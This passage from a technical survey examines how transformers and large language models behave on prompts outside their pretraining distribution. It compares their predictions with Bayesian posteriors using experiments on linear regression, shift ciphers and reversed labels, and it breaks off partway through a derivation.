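If transformers learn general algorithms, as *Transcending Bayesian Inference* hypothesizes, one candidate is the induction head, a part of a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. This procedure can work on a pair of tokens that never appeared together in training. For this reason, *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) suggests that some in-context learning should carry over to patterns outside the support of the training data. However, its theory covers only prompts from the training distribution, and it leaves testing this prediction to future work.

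### Same architecture, different answers

Müller and colleagues trained 100 small networks on the inputs 0 and 1, using the same architecture, optimizer, learning rate and batch size. The networks' predictions still differed for inputs between 0 and 1, which is direct evidence that architecture alone does not determine a model's behaviour there. With only two distinct training examples, random batching could hardly explain the differences, so they must come mainly from the networks' initial weights.

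The experiment used plain feedforward networks and two training points, which constrain a function much less than a large body of text does, so it doesn't show that language models vary as much. But Reizinger and colleagues' 20 transformers also shared an architecture, an optimizer and a training set, and their scores on impossible prompts still differed by up to 29 points.

The optimizer can favour one solution over others with the same loss. Reizinger and colleagues cite research on matrix factorization, where a model learns some entries of a matrix and has to fill in the rest. The missing entries never affect the loss, much like predictions after impossible prompts. Suppose the top row of a 2 × 2 matrix is 1, 2 and the bottom row starts with 3. Any value for the last entry gives zero loss. But gradient descent on a product of several matrices tends towards low-rank solutions if it starts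 from small weights. Here, low rank means that the rows are multiples of each other, so the missing entry is 6. The model could represent any other number equally well, so this answer comes from how training searches for a solution.

Reizinger and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Hong Liu and colleagues embedded a small transformer in a larger one without changing the function it computes. This gave the larger architecture two solutions with the same pretraining loss, the embedded network and the one that ordinary training found. Ordinary training found a solution in a flatter region of the loss, where small changes to the weights affect the loss less. After fine-tuning, the two networks differed by 10 percent in accuracy on later tasks.

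Other errors recur in every network. For example, the eight best networks of Müller and colleagues all predicted exaggerated waves for sloped sines. These networks came from a search over numbers of layers, embedding sizes, learning rates and batch sizes, so the cause is more likely to be a shared feature of the architecture than any single setting or seed. This suggests testing claims about architecture by retraining with different seeds and settings to see whether the behaviour persists.

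If a behaviour also persists when the architecture changes, the architecture is probably not the cause. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) compares how five architectures extrapolate after training on sequences of moves, for example in the board game Othello. Two different Othello positions can allow exactly the same legal moves. All five architectures, from simple recurrent networks to transformers and Mamba, distinguished such positions less well than positions with different legal moves. The transformer scored 0.46 on positions with the same legal moves and 0.63 on positions with different ones, where a higher score means a clearer distinction. Training to predict the next move rewards a network for identifying legal moves, so this shared tendency may well come from the training task.

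### Falling back on the nearest example

A network's predictions can also move away from the Bayesian answer gradually, while the prompt is still possible under the prior. Müller and colleagues observed this in a transformer trained on functions with a single upward or downward step. They gave it example points on horizontal lines at different heights. When the lines were close together, the prompt was fairly likely under the prior, and the network's predictions were close to the exact posterior predictive. As they moved the lines further apart, the prompt became less likely, and the network increasingly predicted the value of the nearest example.

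A nearest-neighbour prediction relies on the prompt and ignores what the model learned in training about the shape of the functions. It is a natural fallback for a transformer, because attention computes weighted averages over the examples and can give most of the weight to the most similar one. The experiment doesn't show that the network computed its predictions this way.

Müller and colleagues describe the change as a decline in prediction quality, which is correct relative to the exact posterior. But the predictions could have moved closer to the function that generated the data, since the exact posterior under this prior is much too flat for a function that steps up and then down again. This is a single example, and other networks may fall back on something else.

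The fallback also makes it harder to use training data to control behaviour on strange prompts. Müller and colleagues recommend avoiding impossible inputs by widening the training data, as they did by adding noise to the inputs 0 and 1. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) applies a related idea by building perturbation into the language model's architecture. Noise makes the surrounding prompts possible, but if they remain rare enough, the network may still depart from the posterior.

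A broader view of a problem does not always help a network learn the intended rule either. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares models that solve subproblems recursively with models that reason in one long chain of thought, which gives them a broader view of the problem. Given enough data, the two do about equally well on familiar problems. In new domains the broader view can be a disadvantage, because it can make a wrong rule easier to describe than the intended one. With the strings of a's and b's, for example, the rule "add b's until there are enough" fits every training string as well as the full counting rule does, and it is simpler to follow because it never requires adding an a to reach the right count.

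### An exact case: linear attention

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, derived a formula for a trained network's predictions that lets us separate the effects of architecture, initialization and data. Their network is a single attention layer without the softmax. Each training prompt contains N example pairs (x_i, y_i) and a query input x_q. The inputs are vectors drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Λ. The labels are y_i = ⟨w, x_i⟩, without noise, and the hidden task is the weight vector w, drawn from a standard Gaussian. The network is trained to predict ⟨w, x_q⟩ by minimizing squared error.

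Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, reaches a global minimum of the loss from a certain family of random initial weights. They assume unlimited training data. After a prompt with M examples, the trained network predicts

ŷ = x_qᵀ Γ⁻¹ [ (1/M) Σ_i y_i x_i ]

Γ = (1 + 1/N) Λ + (tr(Λ)/N) I

where tr(Λ) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Λ and I is the identity matrix.

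In one dimension, with training inputs of variance 1, Γ is just the number 1 + 2/N. Since every label is w x_i, the slope that the network predicts is

ŵ = w × (mean of x_i²) / (1 + 2/N)

With long training prompts, the denominator is close to 1. In a long test prompt with inputs of variance 1, the mean of x_i² is close to 1, and the network predicts the correct slope w. But if the test inputs have variance 4, the mean of x_i² is close to 4, and the predicted slope is 4w. After many examples of y = x, the network predicts y = 4x. If the query also comes from the wider distribution, the expected squared error is 36, whereas always predicting zero would give 4.

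Exact Bayesian inference can solve this prompt. The labels contain no noise, so one example with a non-zero input gives the slope as y/x, however widely the inputs are spread. The posterior predictive is well defined because a Gaussian gives positive density to every input. The network's error therefore shows that a model may not match the posterior predictive even when it is well defined and training has reached the lowest loss the architecture allows.

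The cause is that a linear attention layer can multiply and add quantities from the prompt but can't divide by one of them. Least squares, the standard way to fit a line, needs that division because it finds the slope by dividing the sum of x_i y_i by the sum of x_i². Training can only supply a constant in place of the division, and 1/(1 + 2/N) is the constant that minimizes the expected error for inputs of variance 1. The answer therefore depends on the architecture, which fixes its form, and on the training data, which fix the constant. It doesn't depend on the initial weights, as long as they meet the conditions of the theorem.

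Zhang and colleagues prove that the network fails even when the input distribution varies between training prompts. Suppose that all prompts are long, and that half of the training prompts have inputs of variance 1 and half have inputs of variance 4. The best constant is then 17/65, or about 0.26. The network predicts a slope of 1.05w for the wider inputs, which is nearly right, but only 0.26w for the narrower ones, even though they make up half of its training data.

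Rarity doesn't account for the original error either. For a network trained on prompts of 50 examples with inputs of variance 1, the probability that a training prompt has a slope beyond ±10 is about 10⁻²³, and the probability that the mean of its x_i² is 4 or more is about 10⁻¹⁹. The network is wrong by a factor of nearly four on prompts with such large inputs, but it does well on the even rarer prompts with steep slopes, because its prediction is proportional to w and works as well for large slopes as for small ones.

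The formula can give a sensible answer even when there is no posterior. In every training prompt, the examples lie on a straight line through the origin. If the examples in a test prompt follow y = x³, no slope w could have produced them, so the prompt is impossible under the prior. For inputs of variance 1, the network predicts a slope close to the average of x × x³, or x⁴, which is 3 for a standard Gaussian. This is the slope of the best straight-line predictor for such data. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, if the inputs have the same distribution as in training, the network's error approaches that of the best linear predictor as both training and test prompts get longer.

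A single formula thus explains why the network gives a reasonable answer to an impossible prompt and a bad answer to a possible one. Larger transformers with nonlinear layers have no such simple formula. When Zhang and colleagues trained these larger networks on the same kind of problem, the networks handled changes in the input distribution better, especially if that distribution had also varied across the training prompts. A likely reason is that these networks can approximate the missing division, and that learning it reduces their error on varied training prompts.

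## New tasks in regression: when models depart from their pretraining prior

Experiments with linear regression can show whether a network handles a new task by following Bayes' rule or departing from it, because simple formulas give both the exact Bayesian prediction under the pretraining tasks and the best prediction if the task could be any linear function.

Each prompt in these experiments lists examples (x_j, y_j). The inputs x_j are vectors of D numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian, and the labels follow

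y_j = w · x_j + ε_j

where w is a hidden vector of D coefficients and ε_j is Gaussian noise with variance σ². The task is the vector w. Before pretraining, the experimenters draw M such vectors, w₁ to w_M, from a standard Gaussian, and every pretraining prompt uses one of them, chosen at random. A test prompt can use a freshly drawn w, which is then a task outside the prior.

Gaussian noise can take any value, so every set of labels has positive density under every function on the list. The exact posterior therefore exists even when the examples come from a new function, and we can compare a network's predictions with it.

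### Two reference predictors

A network trained on squared error aims at the posterior mean of the label. Under the pretraining prior, this means averaging the listed functions in proportion to how well they fit the examples:

ŵ_discrete = Σ_i p_i w_i, with p_i ∝ exp( −Σ_j (y_j − w_i · x_j)² / 2σ² )

The second predictor is ridge regression, a version of least squares that pulls the coefficients slightly towards zero:

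ŵ_ridge = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here the rows of X are the inputs so far, y lists their labels and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression is also Bayesian, but its prior is the standard Gaussian over all vectors w, including those that pretraining never used.

The two can disagree sharply. Suppose D is 1, the noise variance is 0.25, and pretraining used only the slopes 1 and −1. The prompt comes from a new function with slope 0.5, and its first example is x = 1, y = 0.5. Slope 1 misses this label by 0.5 and slope −1 misses it by 1.5, so the odds favor slope 1 by about 55 to 1. The table shows the predicted slopes as similar examples accumulate, when every input is 1 or −1 and the noise happens to be zero.

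| Examples | Discrete predictor | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

On a new task, the discrete predictor settles on the wrong slope, as a misspecified posterior does, while ridge regression approaches the right one. The discrete predictor is better on a pretraining task. If the prompt comes from slope 1, it predicts 0.999 after one example, while ridge regression predicts 0.80. A network can't match each predictor on the tasks where that predictor is better, and its training loss favours the discrete one.

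### A threshold in the number of functions

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied M, the number of pretraining functions, and checked which predictor a transformer resembled. Each function had eight coefficients, each prompt contained up to 16 examples, and the noise had a variance of 0.25. The main network had eight layers and was trained on 128 million prompts.

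When pretraining used up to about 64 functions, the network's error closely followed the discrete predictor's and was very low on pretraining functions but high on new ones. With more functions, the network moved towards ridge regression and did much better than the discrete predictor on new functions.

With up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) pretraining functions, training on more prompts per function moved the network closer to the discrete predictor, at least on those functions. From 2¹⁵ (32,768) functions, it moved the network closer to ridge regression, even though the extra prompts gave the network more chances to learn the list. Raventós and colleagues call the point between these values the task-diversity threshold. They found it in the same place whether they enlarged the batches or trained for more steps.

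A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² functions. Raventós and colleagues trained this network for four times as long as in their first runs, and the threshold did not change. Below the threshold, the network first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. With four times as many functions, this turning point came about twice as late. Above the threshold, the network did not move away from ridge regression during training, although the trend at smaller numbers of functions suggested that it would. A reversal after much longer training remains possible.

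Above the threshold, the network doesn't reach the discrete predictor, even though that predictor has a clearly lower loss on ordinary training prompts. With 32,768 functions, 15 examples usually identify the right one, so the discrete predictor's expected squared error is almost down to the noise variance of 0.25. The error of ridge regression is still about 0.3 higher, because it has to estimate eight coefficients from 15 noisy labels.

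The network therefore succeeds on new functions because it does not match the pretraining posterior. If it minimized its training loss exactly, it would predict new functions as badly as the discrete predictor does. Raventós and colleagues tested functions halfway between two pretraining functions. The discrete predictor failed on them at every value of M in this test, while the network pretrained on 32,768 functions did as well as ridge regression.

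### Is the network just short of memory?

A simple explanation is that the network can't store so many functions precisely. The main network has about eight times as many weights in its layers as the small one, and its threshold is also about eight times higher, as one would expect if memory were the limit.

Other results don't fit this explanation. Widening the main network didn't raise its threshold. In a larger network, the threshold rose with the number of coefficients, from roughly 2¹⁴ functions with eight coefficients to 2¹⁶ with 32, although longer vectors take more memory, which should have lowered the threshold. Raventós and colleagues also tested the idea that the network remembers every function, but only vaguely. They replaced each function in the discrete predictor with a small Gaussian cloud. The network still did better on new functions than this predictor, even when they tuned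 the cloud's width for the best results on those functions.

They suggest instead that an inductive bias, which they call implicit regularization, leads the network to stop relying on its list of pretraining functions. Two results support this. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, lowered the threshold, though it also made predictions worse. Networks trained on many functions also ended up in the same low-loss region of weight space as networks that saw a new function in every prompt. Ridge regression works for any list of functions, whereas the discrete predictor must store more numbers for each function added, so ridge regression may be easier to learn once the list is long.

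When Raventós and colleagues drew the functions from a Laplace distribution, networks above the threshold matched the best predictor for that distribution instead of ridge regression, so ridge regression was not built into them. The networks had in effect inferred the population from a sample of functions. The new test functions came from that same population, so they were only mildly novel.

### Recovering the posterior from continuations

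Agreement with ridge regression in squared error doesn't show that a network has the corresponding beliefs about the coefficients w. Aswadi and colleagues illustrate this with one example, x = (1, 1) and y = 1. A Gaussian prior gives a posterior centred on the coefficients (0.5, 0.5). A prior that expects some coefficients to be close to zero can give a posterior with the same mean but a very different shape. Both posteriors then give the same mean prediction for the input (1, −1), but the labels predicted under the Gaussian prior form one cluster, while those predicted under the other prior form two.

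Aswadi and colleagues instead use **predictive Monte Carlo**, the method of sampling continuations from their coin test. For regression, each continuation adds 56 random inputs to a prompt of eight examples, with labels sampled one at a time from the network's own predictions. A least-squares fit to all 64 pairs then gives one sample of w, and they use 100 continuations per prompt. The estimates are slightly noisy, because the fitted coefficients would vary by about 0.07 even if the network were certain of w.

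Aswadi and colleagues trained 17 two-layer transformers of about 3.5 million parameters, each on a list of functions, with list lengths from one to 65,536. With eight functions, the recovered prior matched the list, and on prompts from those functions the recovered posterior matched the discrete posterior. With longer lists, the recovered posterior moved towards the Gaussian prior's posterior, on both familiar and new functions. This 2026 replication confirms the shift that Raventós and colleagues saw in predictions. It used one random seed and a different output layer, so it supports the general pattern more than any exact threshold.

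With a list of 32 functions, the recovered posterior first approached the Gaussian-prior posterior during training and later specialized to the list. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2024) also describes transformers that generalize to a large set of tasks early in pretraining and then forget them. For short lists, stopping training early can therefore make a network better at new tasks but worse at the tasks it is training on.

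When a network pretrained on eight functions was prompted with a new one, the recovered posterior matched neither reference. This result is still hard to interpret, because the network's actual posterior may have differed from both references, or the method may have failed to recover it. Predictive Monte Carlo assumes that long continuations eventually behave like examples of a single fixed task, in an order that doesn't matter. A perfectly trained network would satisfy this assumption, but Aswadi and colleagues didn't verify it for theirs, and they say that no computationally practical test exists. A match between the recovered posterior and a known one supports the method, but this check isn't available for new functions when the list of pretraining functions is short.

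### Training on part of a sphere

Raventós and colleagues left gaps between their pretraining functions, but the functions were spread over the whole space. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, excluded an entire region from pretraining. Each vector w had ten coefficients and length 1, so it lay on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. In pretraining, w came from a cap, the part of the surface within an angle φ of a fixed direction. They trained 12 networks, with φ from 15° to 180°, and tested each on functions from the whole sphere, using prompts of 50 examples.

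With caps narrower than about 120°, the networks did well on functions from the cap and worse on functions outside it. From about 120°, they did almost equally well everywhere, even on functions pointing directly away from the centre of the cap. The pattern was the same in networks with two, three and ten layers.

The main experiments had no noise, so ten examples normally determine w exactly. If w lies outside the cap, no pretraining function could have produced those examples. The prompt then has probability zero, and the posterior is undefined. The success at 120° is therefore generalization to a case where Bayes' rule gives no prediction, so it can't count as a departure from the rule.

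In a second experiment, Goddard and colleagues added noise with a variance of 0.25, which means the posterior exists for every prompt. The networks generalized to the whole sphere once the training cap reached about 135°. The Bayesian estimate is an average of points on the cap, so it can lie inside the sphere. Goddard and colleagues argue instead that it must lie on the cap, and so can do no better for a function elsewhere than the nearest point on the cap. For a 135° cap and a function at the opposite pole, that point has a squared error of 0.59, whereas an average of points around the cap's edge could in principle reduce the error to 0.09. With 50 noisy examples, though, chance differences usually make the posterior favour one part of the edge, so the average stays close to that part. Exact inference therefore still does badly near the opposite pole, and networks must again depart from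 it to predict well there.

The excluded region was smaller than these angles suggest. In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so a 120° cap covers about 94 percent of it and a 135° cap covers more than 99 percent. But Goddard and colleagues found the same transition near 120° in three dimensions, where such a cap covers only 75 percent, so the proportion covered can't determine where the transition occurs.

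Goddard and colleagues varied both the angle of the cap and the number of training functions, from 4 to 2,048. Networks trained on few functions failed even on other functions from the cap. Those trained on many functions from a narrow cap generalized across the cap but not beyond it, and only those trained on many functions from a wide cap generalized to the whole sphere.

### Functions of a new kind

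The functions outside the cap were still linear. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, tested whether transformers could learn functions of a different kind. They trained each GPT-2-type transformer on one kind of function (linear functions of 20 inputs, quadratic functions, or small neural networks) and tested it on all three.

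Each transformer reached nearly zero error on new functions of the kind it was pretrained on. Its error on the other kinds approached, given enough examples, that of a function of the pretraining kind fitted to the same examples by gradient descent. For example, a transformer trained on linear functions responded to quadratic examples much as a linear function fitted to them would.

A peak in the error supports this reading. Transformers trained on linear or quadratic functions did especially badly on other kinds of function when the prompt had exactly 20 examples. Fitting 20 coefficients to 20 examples forces the fit through every point, so any mismatch between the fitted kind of function and the examples can produce very large coefficients. Linear regression is known to produce this peak, and a transformer that had learned the new kind of function would not be expected to show it.

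These prompts had no noise, so a prompt with more than 20 quadratic examples had probability zero for a transformer trained on linear functions. The transformer's response resembles that of the linear-attention network, which fits the best linear function to any data. Even a good linear fit may be worthless here, because Wang and colleagues' quadratic functions square each input before multiplying it by a coefficient, and x and x² are uncorrelated for standard Gaussian inputs. With unlimited examples, all the coefficients of the best linear function through the origin are therefore zero.

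Wang and colleagues also report that pretraining on a wider variety of tasks of one kind didn't help transformers with other kinds. Transformers trained on several kinds tended to use whichever kind gave the lowest error on the new task, much as a Bayesian posterior concentrates on the closest available hypothesis when the prior excludes the true one.

### New labels for a familiar rule

Language models can classify reviews when the prompt replaces "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar". Wang and colleagues argue that a model can do this without learning a new task, by finding an example similar to the query and copying its label.

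They tested this in small transformers with a two-part task. A hidden linear function assigned each input a whole number. A random shift, fixed within each prompt, then turned that number into a position in a table of label vectors. To answer, a transformer had to learn the linear function from the examples, find an example with the same number as the query, and copy its label.

Wang and colleagues trained three transformers with shifts of 100–200, 100–1,000 and 100–2,000. They tested them with shifts of 3,000–3,100, which produced labels that none had seen in training. Transformers trained on a wider range of shifts performed better, so they had learned to copy unfamiliar labels from training on varied ones.

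Next, Wang and colleagues replaced the linear function with a quadratic one. The right label usually still appeared in the prompt, but the transformer with the widest range of training shifts now did no better than the others. It could copy a new label, but to find the right example it relied on the linear rule from pretraining to determine which inputs belonged together.

Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast in Llama-3-8B, Meta's 2024 language model. The model had to assign vectors from its own word embeddings to ten labels according to a random linear map. Its accuracy stayed close to the 10 percent expected from guessing, but it did much better when it only had to repeat a label it had already seen for the same input. They attribute the failure to the task's unfamiliarity, because a GPT-2 model could learn the task through training. However, the task would be hard even for an ideal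 learner. The embeddings of Llama-3-8B have 4,096 dimensions, so the map has about 41,000 unknown coefficients, and the prompts had at most about 1,000 examples.

### Which new inputs a simple network can tolerate

A prompt can also pair familiar functions with unfamiliar inputs. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for this case in a transformer with one softmax attention layer. In the paper's setting, every input is one of K perpendicular vectors of length 1, called features. The labels are a noiseless linear function of the input, and all features appear equally often in each prompt. The network only has to find the examples with the same feature as the query and copy their label.

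Its success depends on how much attention goes to those examples. If α is the attention score for the query's own feature and β_n is the score for another feature n, the right feature receives the share

e^α / (e^α + Σ_n e^(β_n))

Training raises α and lowers the β_n. Deng and colleagues then replace the training features with K new perpendicular features and calculate the new scores. If the new features span the same space as the old ones, the difference between the two kinds of score is

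α − β_n = c (1 − a² + a a_n)

where a is the overlap (inner product) of the query's feature with the average direction of the training features, a_n is the same overlap for feature n, and c is a positive number that grows as the training error falls. For the training features, every overlap is 1/√K and the difference is exactly c.

Deng and colleagues prove that if the overlaps change only slightly, the error stays on the order of the training error. The individual features can still move a long way under this condition. For example, rotating all of them around their average direction by any angle leaves every overlap unchanged, so the network performs exactly as well as before.

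The network fails completely under other shifts. If the new features are perpendicular to all the training features, every score is zero and the network spreads its attention equally. The same happens within the original space if the query lies exactly along the average direction, because the query's a is then 1 and every a_n is 0.

Between these extremes, performance declines gradually. With four features and a training target that makes c about 3.1, the right feature receives 88 percent of the attention in training. If every feature tilts by 30° out of the training space, each in its own new direction, the formula gives the right feature a share of 77 percent. That share drops to 42 percent at 60° and 25 percent at 90°, which is chance level.

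A Bayesian who treats the inputs as given would solve all these prompts, since each includes a noiseless label for the query's own feature. The failures occur because the network learned to compare inputs only along directions that occurred in training, and its scores for other directions stay at their initial value of zero. The theorem covers a single layer with a restricted form of attention. Deng and colleagues found broadly similar patterns in the language model BERT after rotating its internal representations.

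### Why some new tasks work

Goddard and colleagues report that networks generalize beyond their pretraining tasks, and Wang and colleagues report that they don't, but the results are compatible. In both sets of experiments, networks pretrained on varied linear functions respond to a new task by approximately fitting a linear function. This works when the new task is a linear function outside the cap, as in Goddard and colleagues' experiments, but not when it is a quadratic function, as in Wang and colleagues'.

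Panwar and colleagues disagree with Wang and colleagues less than their terminology suggests. Panwar and colleagues report that transformers can generalize to unseen "function classes", but they count linear functions with mostly zero coefficients as a different class from linear functions with Gaussian coefficients. A network that has learned to fit linear functions can handle both.

Networks that see only some linear functions in training learn to fit all of them, probably partly because learning from the examples greatly reduces their training error. On a 15° cap, a network that ignores the examples and always uses the function at the centre has a squared error of at most 0.07. Over the whole sphere, the same strategy has an average error of 2, so learning from the examples can reduce the error much more.

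The pretraining functions must also vary in every direction that the new functions use. Early in training on a 45° cap, Goddard and colleagues' network used only the part of each input that lay along the centre of the cap, and it learned to use the rest later. If the pretraining functions never depend on some direction, training does not push the network to use that part of the input. This may explain why transformers could not learn linear functions perpendicular to all those in pretraining, a result that Goddard and colleagues cite from Hill and colleagues. Functions at the opposite pole from a wide cap are further away in angle, but they use only directions that varied in training.

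These considerations fit the results after the fact, but they don't predict a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ functions or a transition at 120°. Goddard and colleagues leave a theory of the transition to future work, and they don't say which prior, if any, would make their networks' predictions Bayesian.

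## Unfamiliar prompts to large language models

In the regression experiments, the researchers chose the pretraining functions, so they could calculate what Bayes' rule predicts for any prompt. With a large language model, nobody can calculate the pretraining probability of even a short prompt. Developers often keep the training text secret, and even if it were available, most prompts would never appear in it, so counting occurrences would not give a useful estimate of their probability.

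### Estimating how rare a prompt is

The obvious substitute is the model's own probability for the prompt. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, tested such estimates on an artificial language in which they could compute the exact probability of every sentence. They generated the language with a GPT-2-type model that they had trained on 1.5 million sentences of web text. They then trained new transformers and an LSTM on a million sentences from this language and compared the networks' probabilities with the true ones for another 500,000 sentences.

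The networks gave too little probability to sentences from the language, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. More training data reduced this underestimation but didn't remove it. The networks also tended to give too much probability to sentences that LeBrun and colleagues had deliberately corrupted to make them ill-formed. Some shortfall is unavoidable on average, because the mean shortfall in log probability is the KL divergence between the true distribution and the network's. The dependence on rarity and the overestimation of ill-formed sentences are therefore more informative than the average shortfall.

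A few-shot prompt with strange labels might resemble either a rare but well-formed text or a corrupted one, and the two cases need corrections in opposite directions. The size of the error may also differ in today's much larger models.

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, estimate a prior over tasks instead of the probability of a prompt. They use shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. They gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters, asked which shift had produced them, and recorded the probability of each of the 26 possible answers. Random strings give no evidence for any particular shift, so any consistent preference must come from the model. The models clearly preferred some shifts over others, and these preferences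 differed from model to model.

When the prompts contain no evidence, however, their estimate is essentially the average of the model's log-probabilities for each answer. A model that gave the number 3 a high probability in any context would appear to have a prior in favour of a shift of 3. Cheng and colleagues don't assume that the models use Bayesian inference, and they describe the prior as a summary of behaviour. It isn't an estimate of how often each cipher occurs in the training data.

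Most experimenters avoid absolute probabilities and compare a common prompt with a similar but rarer one. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025), for example, substitutes rarer inputs or formats in tasks such as counting and capitalization. Such a comparison only requires knowing which prompt is rarer, so it can't establish that a prompt has probability zero. The prompts in the experiments below are more likely to have negligible probability or to involve tasks outside the prior.

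### Reversed and arbitrary labels

Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, gave models 32 examples from tasks with two labels, such as sentences marked "positive" or "negative", and reversed some or all of the labels. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed fully reversed examples would score close to 0 percent, one that guessed would score 50 percent, and one that ignored the reversal would keep its usual accuracy.

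Reversing every label lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 90.3 to 22.5 percent and that of Google's PaLM models to as low as 31 percent. The accuracy of the original GPT-3 models fell to about the level of guessing but not clearly below it, and that of small models generally changed little.

Suppose a Bayesian predictor's prior includes an ordinary task, whose labels are right 95 percent of the time, and a reversed task, whose labels are wrong 95 percent of the time. Each reversed example then multiplies the odds in favour of the reversed task by 19. If that task is a billion times rarer than the ordinary one in the pretraining data, the odds are about even after seven examples and 17 to 1 in its favour after eight. The ordinary task would have to be about 10⁴¹ times as common to outweigh 32 reversed examples. So if the prior includes the reversed task at all, exact Bayesian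 inference almost certainly follows the reversed labels, even though the prompt has negligible probability under that prior.

If no training text reverses the labels, the task is outside the prior, and the posterior moves to the best remaining explanation. This could be a task with random labels, which each reversed example favours over the ordinary task by ten to one. The model would then guess, as the GPT-3 models did. If the prior contains only the ordinary task, accuracy does not change. A Bayesian who can choose the prior after seeing the results can therefore explain all of them.

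The three PaLM models have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters but the same training data, so they share one prior and one posterior predictive. If they all performed exact inference, they would respond to reversed labels in the same way, but Wei and colleagues found that the ability to follow such labels emerges with size. At least some of the models must therefore depart from the posterior predictive. This is unsurprising for rare prompts, since the loss barely constrains predictions there. Larger networks may match the posterior predictive on rarer prompts than smaller ones do.

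In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) argue theoretically that larger models are more sensitive to noise in the prompt. If so, following reversed labels needn't mean that larger models are better at inferring the task. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) finds the same behaviour consistent with Bayesian learning, using Dirichlet distributions, which represent prior knowledge as a number of imaginary earlier examples. This explanation came after the results, and it can fit either fast adaptation or almost none, depending on the number of imaginary examples chosen.

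*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels than with ordinary ones, even with the longest prompts tested. Under Bayes' rule, a difference in prior probability should matter less as examples accumulate, so either the reversed task was missing from the prior or the models gave the examples less weight than the rule requires.

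More recent small models resemble GPT-3 in this respect. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that, after reversed examples, predictions agreed with the reversed labels 51.6 percent of the time on one sentiment dataset and 52.6 percent on another, about what guessing would give. A similar conflict arises when a prompt states a false premise instead of showing examples. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), premises that contradicted memorized facts reduced accuracy from 74.8 to 41.2 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2 to 36.0 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model.

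Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which removes the conflict. Large models lost very little accuracy, and small models lost more. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the two smaller PaLM models did no better than guessing, while the largest did much better.

The Bayesian prediction depends on how broadly one defines a task. A prior that allows only "positive" and "negative" as sentiment labels would predict failure, while one that includes arbitrary codes, like those in answer keys and glossaries, would predict success. Small transformers trained on such codes can learn to copy unfamiliar labels. In either case, sentiment classification itself is familiar. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) point out that models can perform well even when the labels in the prompt are random, and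 suggest that models may often recover a task from training instead of learning a new one.

### Common and rare versions of one task

Researchers can only guess how often tasks with reversed labels occur in training text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) chose tasks whose frequency they could estimate from public collections of web text. Their main example is the shift cipher. People in online forums often use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide puzzle hints. A shift of 3 is the historical Caesar cipher, and a shift of 1 is a common textbook example. The other shifts are much rarer.

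Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, explain that shift ciphers separate how common a task is from how complex it is. Decoding rot-13 takes at least as much counting as decoding rot-2, so if a model does better on rot-13, complexity can't be the reason.

McCoy and colleagues told GPT-4 the shift, showed it one example and asked it to decode 100 ordinary sentences. It decoded 82 percent correctly for a shift of 1, 76 percent for a shift of 3, but only 2 percent for a shift of 2. Its accuracy was below 3 percent for every shift other than 1, 3 and 13. The table compares these results with those for other pairs of tasks.

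| Common version | Rarer version | Ratio of frequencies in web text | GPT-4, common | GPT-4, rarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | Decode rot-2 | about 60 | 51% | 2% |
| Sort words alphabetically | Sort in reverse order | about 150 | 80% | 32% |
| Pig Latin with "-way" | Pig Latin with "-hay" | 8.5 | 42% | 23% |
| Sort numbers in descending order | Sort in ascending order | 1.5 | 80% | 82% |

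(Pig Latin moves the opening consonants of a word to its end and adds "-ay". The variants differ only in what they add to words that begin with a vowel.)

The last pair is a useful control because its frequencies are similar, and accuracy hardly differs. But frequency counts don't fully predict accuracy. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in the collection that McCoy and colleagues used, yet GPT-4 did better on rot-1 and rot-3. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mix of documents.

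Rot-2 text may be an example of a prompt that has negligible probability even though its task is inside the prior, since a few web pages use that cipher. If those pages usually decode it correctly, a model doing exact Bayesian inference would perform equally well on rot-2 and rot-13. The prompt names the shift, so the rarity of rot-2 in other documents doesn't matter, and each coded sentence has only one correct solution. GPT-4's low accuracy on rot-2 is therefore evidence that it departs from the posterior predictive distribution.

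McCoy and colleagues nevertheless predicted the errors in advance with Bayes' rule, by adding the assumption that the model has learned the cipher imperfectly. The probability of an answer given the coded text is proportional to

p(coded text | answer) × p(answer)

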